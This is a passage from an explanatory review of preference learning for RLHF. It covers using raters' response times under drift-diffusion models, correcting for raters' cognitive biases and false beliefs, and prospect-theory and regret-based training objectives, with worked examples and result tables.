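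Their theory shows how much each kind of data contributes. For a pair with $v = 2$ and $b = 1$, a choice with its time has a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.07 for the choice alone. For two equally good options, the weights are the same. (With many different pairs, the proof applies the shortest mean time to all of them, so it guarantees a smaller advantage than this comparison suggests.)

Li, Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on a search for a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of time. They fitted a DDM to each participant in three published datasets and used the fitted models to simulate new choices and response times. Using response times consistently reduced the number of wrong recommendations. Asking mainly about close pairs, where a choice alone is most informative, did worse than both methods that ignored closeness, partly because close pairs take longest to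 answer. However, the simulated people followed the DDM exactly, so these results show how useful response times would be if the model were right.

The method works best when each pair has several answers. Dividing a single choice by its own time gives a biased estimate of the drift because very fast choices have too much influence. With $b = 1$, the average of these ratios is 0.89 when the true drift is 0.5, and 2.93 when it is 2.

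Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a method for data with one label per pair. They train one model to predict the mean time $\hat t$ for a pair from its content, and another to make a rough estimate $\tilde r$ of the reward gap. With $b = 1$, the final estimate $r$ is the one that minimises the average of

$$\big(y - (T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

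where $y$ is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and $T$ is the recorded time.

The middle term makes the result less sensitive to errors in $\hat t$. Suppose the true gap is 2 and $\hat t$ is 10% too high. Without the middle term, the estimated gap would be 1.82. With it, the estimate is exactly 2 if the rough estimate $\tilde r$ is right, and 1.96 if $\tilde r$ is 20% too low. The error in the result depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the result is good even when both models are mediocre. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

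Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. This fits the table above, where choices give little information about large gaps.

They also ran simulations in which a random neural network supplied the true rewards for 2,000 pairs. The table shows the final reward model's error in recovering the gaps, and how much reward it lost by picking the worse option in new pairs. Lower is better for both.

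| Method | Squared error, $b$ = 0.5 | Squared error, $b$ = 2.5 | Reward lost, $b$ = 0.5 | Reward lost, $b$ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 13.1 | 20.2 | 0.298 | 0.376 |
| With times, no middle term | 10.3 | 13.2 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| With times and middle term | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

At the higher boundary, using response times halved the squared error but reduced the lost reward by only 18%, and the middle term made little difference to that reduction. Picking the better of two options doesn't require an accurate estimate of the gap between them. Reinforcement learning does use the size of the gap, but the experiment did not include it.

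Another test used images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated images. The method again did better than learning from choices alone. But the test didn't use the dataset's human choices. The scores came from an existing reward model, and the choices and response times came from a simulated DDM. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that all raters share one reward function, so their method treats differences in taste as noise.

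### Adapting to an unfamiliar person

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to predict the choices of people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, receives a few examples of a new person's choices and predicts the next one without being retrained.

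Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer cannot always recover a person's preference weights from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The network averages the examples and multiplies the result by numbers that are fixed after training. Suppose answers differ in one feature, such as whether they include an example, and a person gives that feature a weight of θ. With the boundary that Sun and colleagues use, the person's mean choice is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. To recover these weights, the network would have to multiply by 2.2 for the first person and by 4.1 for the second. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time gives a value proportional to the weight, so the same multiplier works for both people.

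The paper describes adaptation from binary labels as fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, but its proof shows only that a simplified network cannot do it. The labels do contain the necessary information, because under the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from unlimited choices.

The mathematics also requires several people with identical preferences to answer every pair, so that their choices and response times can be averaged. Sun and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated people and on real choices by 42 participants. The participants chose between two options, each of which gave them an equal chance of getting either of two foods. GPT-2 received 16 examples for each prediction about food.

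| Data | People | Accuracy from choices alone | Accuracy with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | Different from those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices | Similar to those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices | Different from those in training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The 7.4-point gain for unfamiliar people's food choices is some of the better evidence for this approach, because the response times came from real decisions. The gain fell to 2.4 points when the network was given only four examples. Response times slightly reduced accuracy for familiar simulated people, perhaps because the choices already contained most of the information the network needed.

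### Averaging over people who each answer once

Many preference datasets are anonymous and contain too few labels per person to estimate anyone's preferences separately. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how response times could still reveal the average utility gap across a group. Estimates based on choices alone may get this average wrong when a dataset combines people with different preferences, particularly if a minority feels strongly. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) assumed that the boundary was known, while the newer method estimates it.

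The method multiplies each choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its time, and then takes the average. With $c_k = (2k+1)b$, the weight is

$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(c_k^2/t - 1\right) e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (-1)^k\, c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/2t}}$$

The formula gives faster choices more weight. With $b = 1$, a choice that takes 0.25 time units has a weight of 3, one that takes 0.5 units has a weight of about 1, and one that takes 1 unit has a weight of 0.16. After 2 units, the weight is close to zero. If three people each take 1 unit to choose A and a fourth takes 0.25 units to choose B, the average is −0.63, so the estimate favours B. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weight whose average is right for every drift. It therefore also gives the right average for a group of people with different drifts, even if each person answers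 only once, provided everyone has the same boundary.

To estimate the boundary, they use the fastest choices. Evidence can reach a boundary almost instantly only through a lucky burst of noise, and such bursts are rarer when the boundary is further away. Let $L(\lambda)$ be the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all recorded times. When λ is large, slow choices contribute almost nothing to this average. The estimate is

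$$\hat b = \frac{\ln L(\lambda) - \ln L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

This part of the method looks fragile, because the fastest choices are also the ones most likely to be careless. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 labels on pairs of equally good answers and a true boundary of 1. With the value of λ that Echenique and colleagues use for a dataset of that size, the estimated boundary would fall to about 0.6 if 1% of the labels came from people who clicked after 0.05 time units without reading. A fixed reading delay of 0.1 units, a tenth of the mean decision time, would instead raise the estimate to about 2.1. Echenique and colleagues derive a corrected formula for a fixed delay but leave delays that vary from person to person for future work.

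They also examine what happens when some people are more cautious than others. As λ grows, a simpler version of the estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the group, so the least cautious raters would set the boundary for everyone. If caution varies mainly by type of task or interface, estimating a separate boundary for each type would help.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on a published experiment about delayed rewards. On each trial, a participant chose between a smaller reward that day and a reward of 10 delayed by one day to one year. The data include 13,793 trials from 98 people. They first fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the results to get a target. They then removed the names, drew random samples of the trials, and checked how closely the direction of each method's estimate matched that of the target.

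With 5,000 trials, the new method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These similarities correspond to angles of about 3.6° and 6.5°, so using response times removed nearly half of the error. However, the error was already small, and the preferences had only two components, the amount of money and the delay. The target also came from choices, not from an independent measure of what people value. The experiment therefore shows that response times can partly make up for missing names, but not that they reveal preferences better than a good set of choices from each person.

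Comparing strength of preference between people is also difficult. If two raters make identical choices but one takes a quarter of the time, the faster rater appears in the DDM to have preferences twice as strong and to be half as cautious. A method that assumes everyone is equally cautious will give the faster rater's choices even more weight. But that rater may just read faster. Echenique and colleagues see response time as a way to measure strength of preference, so that a system can add up utilities instead of counting votes. This would give quick people more influence than slow ones who care just as much.

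### Ranking times instead of measuring them

*ResponseRank* presents a more cautious method that uses only the order of the times. It compares each rater's times with one another, so it doesn't matter that some people are faster than others. Instead of using the DDM's formula, it assumes only that, within each group of comparisons, a faster choice tends to mean a stronger preference.

Suppose a rater makes one fast choice and one slow one. Let $s_1$ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the fast comparison, and $s_2$ the gap in the slow one. Training maximises the probability

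$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

This formula comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. The probability is 0.49 if the gaps are 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, and 0.22 if they are swapped. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the faster choice, but does not fix how much larger. A comparison with no recorded time can form a group of its own, and the formula then reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

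In simulations with a DDM, the method predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for a standard model trained on choices alone. The correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the gaps rose from 0.50 to 0.56. The simulations included five groups of raters who worked at very different speeds. When the method ignored these differences and ranked everyone's times together, its accuracy fell to 69.9%, well below that of the choice-only model.

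The most informative test used MultiPref, a dataset that has four labels per pair and contains judgements of language-model answers by 227 crowdworkers. The researchers trained reward models with several signals of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that differs from the training data.

The reward model trained with response times performed poorly, although the researchers ranked each rater's times separately and took the length of the texts into account. Using raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement between the four raters raised it by 3.0 points, and a model trained this way matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer pairs.

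The researchers suspect that MultiPref's procedure hid the link between response time and preference strength. Raters also had to say how strong their preference was, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the same raters' times would have helped without the extra questions. Agreement is also much more expensive to collect than response times.

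In the same experiment, a model trained with random rankings did better on held-out MultiPref data than the main model trained on choices alone. The ranking formula seems to reduce overfitting even when the rankings are meaningless, so a gain on this data may not show that the rankings carry information. Random rankings did not improve results on RewardBench 2, so the gain from agreement there probably reflects information about preference strength.

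### What else a response time contains

A rater who compares two long answers may spend most of the time reading. Suppose reading adds 5 time units to every choice in the earlier table. The ratio of mean choice to mean time becomes 0.08 for $v = 0.5$ and 0.18 for $v = 2$, so the stronger preference looks only 2.3 times as strong when it is actually four times as strong. With enough labels, the choices alone would give the correct factor of four, so adding response times without correcting for reading would make the estimate worse.

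Li, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving reading time in the data made little difference. However, their simulations were based on experiments with simple options and assumed a constant delay for each person, whereas reading time for written answers varies with length and difficulty. Echenique and colleagues suggest including text length as a feature that affects the drift. This would account for longer texts being harder to compare, but it would not remove the time spent reading them from the response times.

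Raters also get interrupted. If 19 choices take 0.48 units each and a phone call stretches another to 10, the mean time doubles and the estimated strength of preference halves. The weights used by Echenique and colleagues limit the damage, because they treat the interrupted choice as one the rater hardly cared about. Ranking limits it too, since an interrupted choice can fall no further than the bottom of its group. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times. Eye-tracking would give up the main attraction of response times, which is that they cost almost nothing to collect.

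Caution can also change during a session. If a rater with a drift of 1 lowers their boundary from 1 to 0.5 towards the end of a shift, they pick the better answer 73% of the time instead of 88%, and their mean time drops from 0.76 to 0.23. The ratio doubles, so a method that assumes constant caution would conclude that the rater's preferences had become twice as strong, although only their caution had changed. Comparing times within one rater's data avoids this only if the comparisons also come from the same part of the session.

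Laboratory studies raise doubts about the simple DDM. For a fixed drift and boundary, it predicts that people take just as long, on average, to choose the worse option as the better one. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, found that errors could be faster or slower than correct answers, depending on the task and the instructions. They could explain both patterns only by letting parts of the model vary from trial to trial.

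Slow errors can appear in a dataset even when the DDM is right for each decision. If a dataset contains equal numbers of pairs with drifts of 0.5 and 2, most choices of the worse answer come from the harder pairs, which take longer. The average time is then 0.90 for the worse answer and 0.67 for the better one, even though the two times are equal within each pair. A researcher who fitted a single drift to all the pairs would reject the model because of a difference that came from mixing easy and hard pairs.

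In *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test for a more general version of the model, in which the boundary can change during a decision, for example because people grow impatient and settle for less evidence. They proved that choices and response times together still determine the drift and the boundary. But without a single $b$, the simple ratio no longer equals $v/b$, so the methods of Li, Sawarni and Echenique and their colleagues would all need changes. The ranking method could still work, as long as stronger preferences tended to produce faster choices.

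Better data could settle whether response times help with written answers, but such data are scarce. Echenique and colleagues noted in May 2026 that standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times. MultiPref does, but its times include the time spent on the extra questions. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would ask for the choice before anything else, record when each answer appeared on screen, and have some raters judge the same pairs again. Even then, it would be hard to separate reading time from deciding time, because people often start to prefer one answer before they have finished reading the other.

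## The view that raters err in predictable ways

The drift-diffusion model allows for noise but assumes that the evidence favours the better answer on average. If a rater consistently mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, the evidence favours the wrong answer, and neither more labels nor response times will correct it. Researchers who worry about this believe that bias, limited attention and false beliefs cause much of what looks like noise. They want learning systems to model how raters reason, as well as how often they make mistakes.

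*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a famous example from psychology. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

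### How a bias becomes part of the reward

Researchers often describe someone who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula as Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution in physics with the same form. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that this model accounts for noise in people's choices but not bias.

Suppose that people are best served by a 200-word answer to some question. If $L$ is the length in hundreds of words, let the utility of an answer be $u = -(L-2)^2$. But raters skim, and they take length as a sign of effort, so every extra hundred words adds 1 to their impression of an answer. Their choices then follow

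$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(u_A - u_B + b\,(L_A - L_B)\big), \qquad b = 1$$

A reward model that sees only the choices will learn $u + L$, which predicts them perfectly.

| Length of answer | True utility | Score the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | −1 | 0 |
| 200 words | 0 | 2 |
| 250 words | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 300 words | −1 | 2 |

Because of the raters' bias toward longer answers, a language model trained to get the highest score would write 250 words instead of 200. The bias can also make raters look indecisive. These raters split evenly between a 200-word answer and a 300-word one, but without the bias they would pick the shorter answer 73% of the time.

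Changing β does not help, because it rescales the utility and the bias together and leaves the highest score at 250 words. A developer could instead keep the length term in the choice model and leave it out of the reward, but can't determine $b$ from the labels. People who had no bias and liked longer answers, with a utility of $u + L$, would make the same choices. This is one case of a general impossibility result about inferring preferences and biases together.

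Some biases are easier to deal with, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, because developers can randomise the order. Suppose the true gap between two answers' scores is 1 and coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's score. Averaged over both orders, raters pick the better answer 72% of the time instead of 73%, and the inferred gap is 0.94. Developers can't randomise length because it is part of the answer.

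*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a mathematical defence of the Boltzmann model based on the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the ways of choosing that achieve the same average utility, Boltzmann choice is the most random, so it adds the fewest assumptions. That makes it a sensible default if we know nothing else about raters, but psychologists know a good deal about how people go wrong. Lindner and El-Assady think researchers use simple models mainly because they make learning tractable, and they accept that realistic models will probably make it harder. They want models that differ between people, depend on the setting and change over time. A doctor, for example, may check an AI system's claims more carefully than someone using an assistant on their phone.

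*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further, claiming that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when researchers know the reward, it cannot recover an unknown reward from behaviour. This goes slightly too far, because a rater who guesses on a tenth of pairs doesn't fit the Boltzmann model, yet their choices still show which answer is better. The claim is more convincing for biases that change which answer people choose most often.

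A bias can even be useful once researchers understand it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a choice between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from them.

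### Lowering β for choices that look biased

Horter and colleagues do not model each bias separately. They ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a bias influenced each choice, and then train the reward model with a lower β for choices that look biased. If $D$ is the judge's bias score, from 0 to 1, then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

β falls to a half when the bias score reaches the threshold θ, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With the values they used for their larger dataset, θ = 0.4 and $k$ = 30, a bias score of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives a β of 0.05.

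Suppose four raters answer the Linda question and three of them choose the feminist bank teller. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting score gap is 1.10 in favour of the wrong answer. Any other fixed β changes the size of the gap but not its direction. If the three biased choices have a β of 0.05 and the correct one has 0.95, the best-fitting gap is about 2.5 in favour of the correct answer. The method needs some unbiased labels, because if all four raters chose wrongly, a low β would only slow the learning of the wrong answer.

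The judge scores the rater's choice as well as the question, because someone with statistical training may answer the Linda question correctly, which makes their label especially informative. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely the question was to cause bias, the trained model answered 9.4% of test questions correctly, about the same as with a fixed β. When they used only the score for the chosen answer, the model answered 54.6% correctly.

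They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions inspired by psychologists' findings. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer (or the least biased one) with an answer typical of the bias. They created artificial labels, most of which favoured the biased answer. The table shows how often Mistral 7B, a small language model, gave the correct answer on CogBias after training. Before training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

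| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random ones did no better than β = 1, as the Linda example would suggest. On BRU, with three biased labels for each correct one, the adjusted method got 49.2% right, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions and the difference was not statistically significant. Another model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

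These are large gains, but no person supplied the labels. The questions also had agreed answers, and the trained models only had to reply "A" or "B". Judging two long answers to an everyday question is much harder, because a preference for the longer one may be a bias or a reasonable taste.

### Using a biased judge

Language models pick up many human biases from the text they learn from, and Horter and colleagues note that preference training can add more. A judge may therefore miss the biases it shares with raters. In Horter and colleagues' CogBias results, the benefit depended heavily on how often the judge identified the more biased answer. For the 21 kinds of bias where it did so more than 85% of the time, accuracy on each rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds where it did so less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point.

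Horter and colleagues reply that recognising a bias may be easier than avoiding it, and their results give this some support. The judge for CogBias was another version of Mistral 7B, and it picked out the more biased answer in 82% of pairs, although the untrained model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. But the 82% includes a correction for biases on which the judge's scores were backwards. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find these cases and reverse the scores. Known answers remove the circularity for biases that psychologists have already documented, but not for a bias that nobody has noticed.

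Horter and colleagues also point out that poor judging did not make the trained model worse than it was with a fixed β. This is weak reassurance, because the model with a fixed β was right only 1.8% of the time and could hardly have done worse. In another test, they added random noise to the bias scores until the judge was barely better than chance, and the correct adjustments to β still outweighed the wrong ones. But random noise does not imitate the systematic errors of a judge that shares the raters' biases.

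A judge may also overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large dataset of human choices. When the models predicted or simulated people's choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people maximise their average payoff, than to what people actually chose. Newer models may do better, but a judge with this tendency might look for a sensible reason behind a choice that came from a bias.

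Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks paternalism, since it uses a language model to overrule people's choices. They defend it only for biases that long-running psychological experiments have established. Developers could ask raters to explain doubtful choices, but experiments on choice blindness suggest that people will sometimes justify choices they never made.

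### What raters believe about the system

Raters can also choose badly because they have a false belief about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a rater prefers it because they overestimate the car's skill, training may teach the car to drive near the edge even though it is a mediocre driver.

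In this model, a rater judges each action by what they expect the system to do afterwards. Suppose a risky move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, and a safe move is worth 0. A rater who thinks the system will win 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.6 and prefers it. If the system actually wins only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2. Another rater with the same values who expects the system to win less than half the time would choose the safe move, and the two raters would seem to have different values.

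Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm a rater's false belief can do. If the rater's error about the value of one action is δ, and the system discounts reward by a factor of γ at each later step, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.5, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the system, unlike a language model, learns about each situation separately.

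They also simulated a system that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and made a fixed share of its moves at random. Artificial raters supplied the labels. The table shows the system's average return after training (higher is better).

| Share of random moves | Rater assumes there are none | Rater knows the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
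| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the system was clumsy, but at 10% it was better for the rater to assume it was perfect. So the results only partly support the advice to give raters accurate beliefs.

To see whether beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed people pairs of videos of a simulated car. In each pair, the car followed the same route legally in both videos but drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 from each group.

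People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

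This is reasonable evidence that a short video can change preferences, though the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The evidence that beliefs about the car caused the change is weaker, because the crash may have made people more nervous about driving in general. In written comments, people who had seen the crash raised more concerns about the car's abilities, which fits the researchers' explanation but does not rule out general nervousness.

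Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version does. The examples should be representative, because a developer could steer raters' choices by leaving out failures. With language models, a rater who overestimates a chatbot's accuracy might prefer a confident answer about medicine to one that tells the user to check with a pharmacist.

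### Prospect theory in KTO

Other researchers replace the utility in the standard model with one from psychology. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices between gambles. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or loss relative to a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0\\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0\end{cases}$$

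These are the median values from experiments with money. A gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129, so a loss matters more than twice as much as an equal gain. The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before.

KTO trains a language model on single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It replaces the curve above with a logistic function, which is easier to optimise. Let $r$ be an answer's log ratio, as in DPO, and let $z_0$ be an estimate of the average of $r$ over the new model's own answers. Training maximises a value, which is $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))$ for a bad one. β controls how quickly the value levels off.

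KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison on UltraFeedback, it raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. The score was still 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair.

But KTO leaves out much of prospect theory. Its default settings give good and bad answers equal weight, so they include no loss aversion. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. When they halved the weight on good answers, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. They suggest that some tasks, such as preventing toxic answers, may need more weight on the bad ones. KTO also omits prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, because raters never see the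 probabilities of a language model's answers.

The reference point and the shape of the curve seem to help. Without the reference point, the GSM8K score fell by 4 points, and with a curve more like DPO's it fell by 11. There is a statistical explanation for the curve's benefit. The curve flattens out at both ends, so if the model gives an answer labelled "good" a value of only 0.01, KTO adjusts the model with a weight of about 0.01. Labels that clash with what the model has learned therefore have almost no effect, much as in FA-DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this protects KTO from mislabelled data, at the risk of learning little from difficult but important answers. They did not test whether people value written answers according to this curve.

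### Preferences as regret

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL), Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) assume instead that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how much better things could have gone. For example, one clip might end with a robot arm about to grasp an object, while another shows the arm moving away from it. If the robot earns a reward only for a successful grasp, both clips have a total reward of zero, and the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. A model based on regret predicts that they will prefer the first clip.

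The regret of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from the best possible behaviour, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ and then continues in its usual way, μ. A clumsy robot can make a good move and still fail later. If a learning system is designed as though the robot were perfect, it may rate that move as bad, so PPL records which controller produced each clip. PPL's model is close to Dandekar and colleagues' model, except that theirs uses what the rater believes the robot will do next, and a rater may not know how clumsy the robot is.

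Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot tasks, each with four kinds of dataset. PPL had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 combinations. On picking an object from a bin, it reached 83.5% with one dataset, compared with 62.0% for the best alternative, but it never came first at opening a door. A trained robot controller supplied the labels by estimating regret, so the experiment shows how well PPL works if preferences follow regret. It didn't test whether people's preferences follow regret.

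*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. Its method, RePO, adds a term to DPO's log ratio to account for how the model that wrote an answer would continue it. The table compares RePO with DPO and KTO on two sizes of Qwen3. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an AI judge, and MATH consists of competition problems.

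| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 1.7B | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO clearly beat DPO on most of these tests, but KTO was often better still. A simple explanation is that both methods improve on DPO for reasons that have little to do with human judgement. RePO helped even in the maths training, where no human judgement was involved because the labels marked correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected. If such gains did show which theory of human judgement is right, these results would slightly favour prospect theory without loss aversion over regret.

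Kim and colleagues offer further evidence that RePO reflects human judgment. People tend to rate a solution lower if it stops before the end. When the researchers added training pairs in which a complete solution beat a shortened copy, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO but stayed at about 80% with RePO. They conclude that RePO already has this preference built in. However, in their main comparison, DPO scored 77.3% without the extra pairs, which would make the gain very small.

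In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, Cho argues that a correct model of human judgement will make learning from scarce feedback much more efficient. The proposal includes $7,000 to $9,000 for collecting and labelling human feedback. This data could provide a more direct test, especially if the researchers compared how well regret and total reward predict the same people's choices.

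### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could let a neural network learn how people go wrong instead of choosing a theory themselves. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with demonstrations, in which someone acts to achieve a goal and the system infers what they want. They trained a network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, including any flaws, such as being short-sighted or avoiding risk.

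Shah and colleagues found that learning the planning method could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a trainable network plans only approximately, and replacing an exact planner with one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine flexible learning with what psychologists already know about biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss from approximate planning may now be much smaller. Even with better networks, though, a bias and a taste can produce the same choices.

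Researchers also have far more data on human choices now. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model, called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts what people will do in experiments that researchers can describe in words, including some it was not trained on. The team also used it to find choices that a simpler theory failed to predict, then improved the theory until it predicted as well as Centaur did.

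In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025), several cognitive scientists say that Centaur does not reproduce human thought processes and that its results may not generalise. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports on a later study suggesting that Centaur mostly memorised patterns in its training data.

Even a perfect version of Centaur would not be enough to interpret preference labels. It would predict that the raters in the earlier example split evenly between 200 and 300 words, but the biased reward model predicts that too. Developers need to know what the raters would choose without the bias. Centaur might help them find patterns they had missed, such as a preference for confident wording, but someone would still have to decide which patterns are mistakes.

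No published work seems to use Centaur in this way. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, writes that the use of cognitive models of human decisions for alignment "has not been explored". That overlooks the research on response times, but it is fair for large models like Centaur. Singh mainly hopes that cognitive models could supply artificial preferences when human feedback is scarce. If those models also reproduced people's biases, developers would get more labels with the same mistakes.

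## The view that there is often no settled preference to learn

Researchers who model biases want to know what a rater would choose without those biases, which assumes that the rater had a preference before anyone asked. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted this since the 1960s. They have found that people often put together an answer on the spot, and sometimes answer when they have no opinion. If raters do this often, some labels have no underlying preference for a learning system to recover.

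Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers should check whether raters have settled preferences before deciding how to combine different people's answers. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one AI response is clearly better than the other. They mainly doubt value judgements, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

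### Answers without opinions and answers made on the spot

In 1964, the political scientist Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The pattern of answers changes greatly when surveys add an "I don't know" option, which raters who have to pick A or B don't have.

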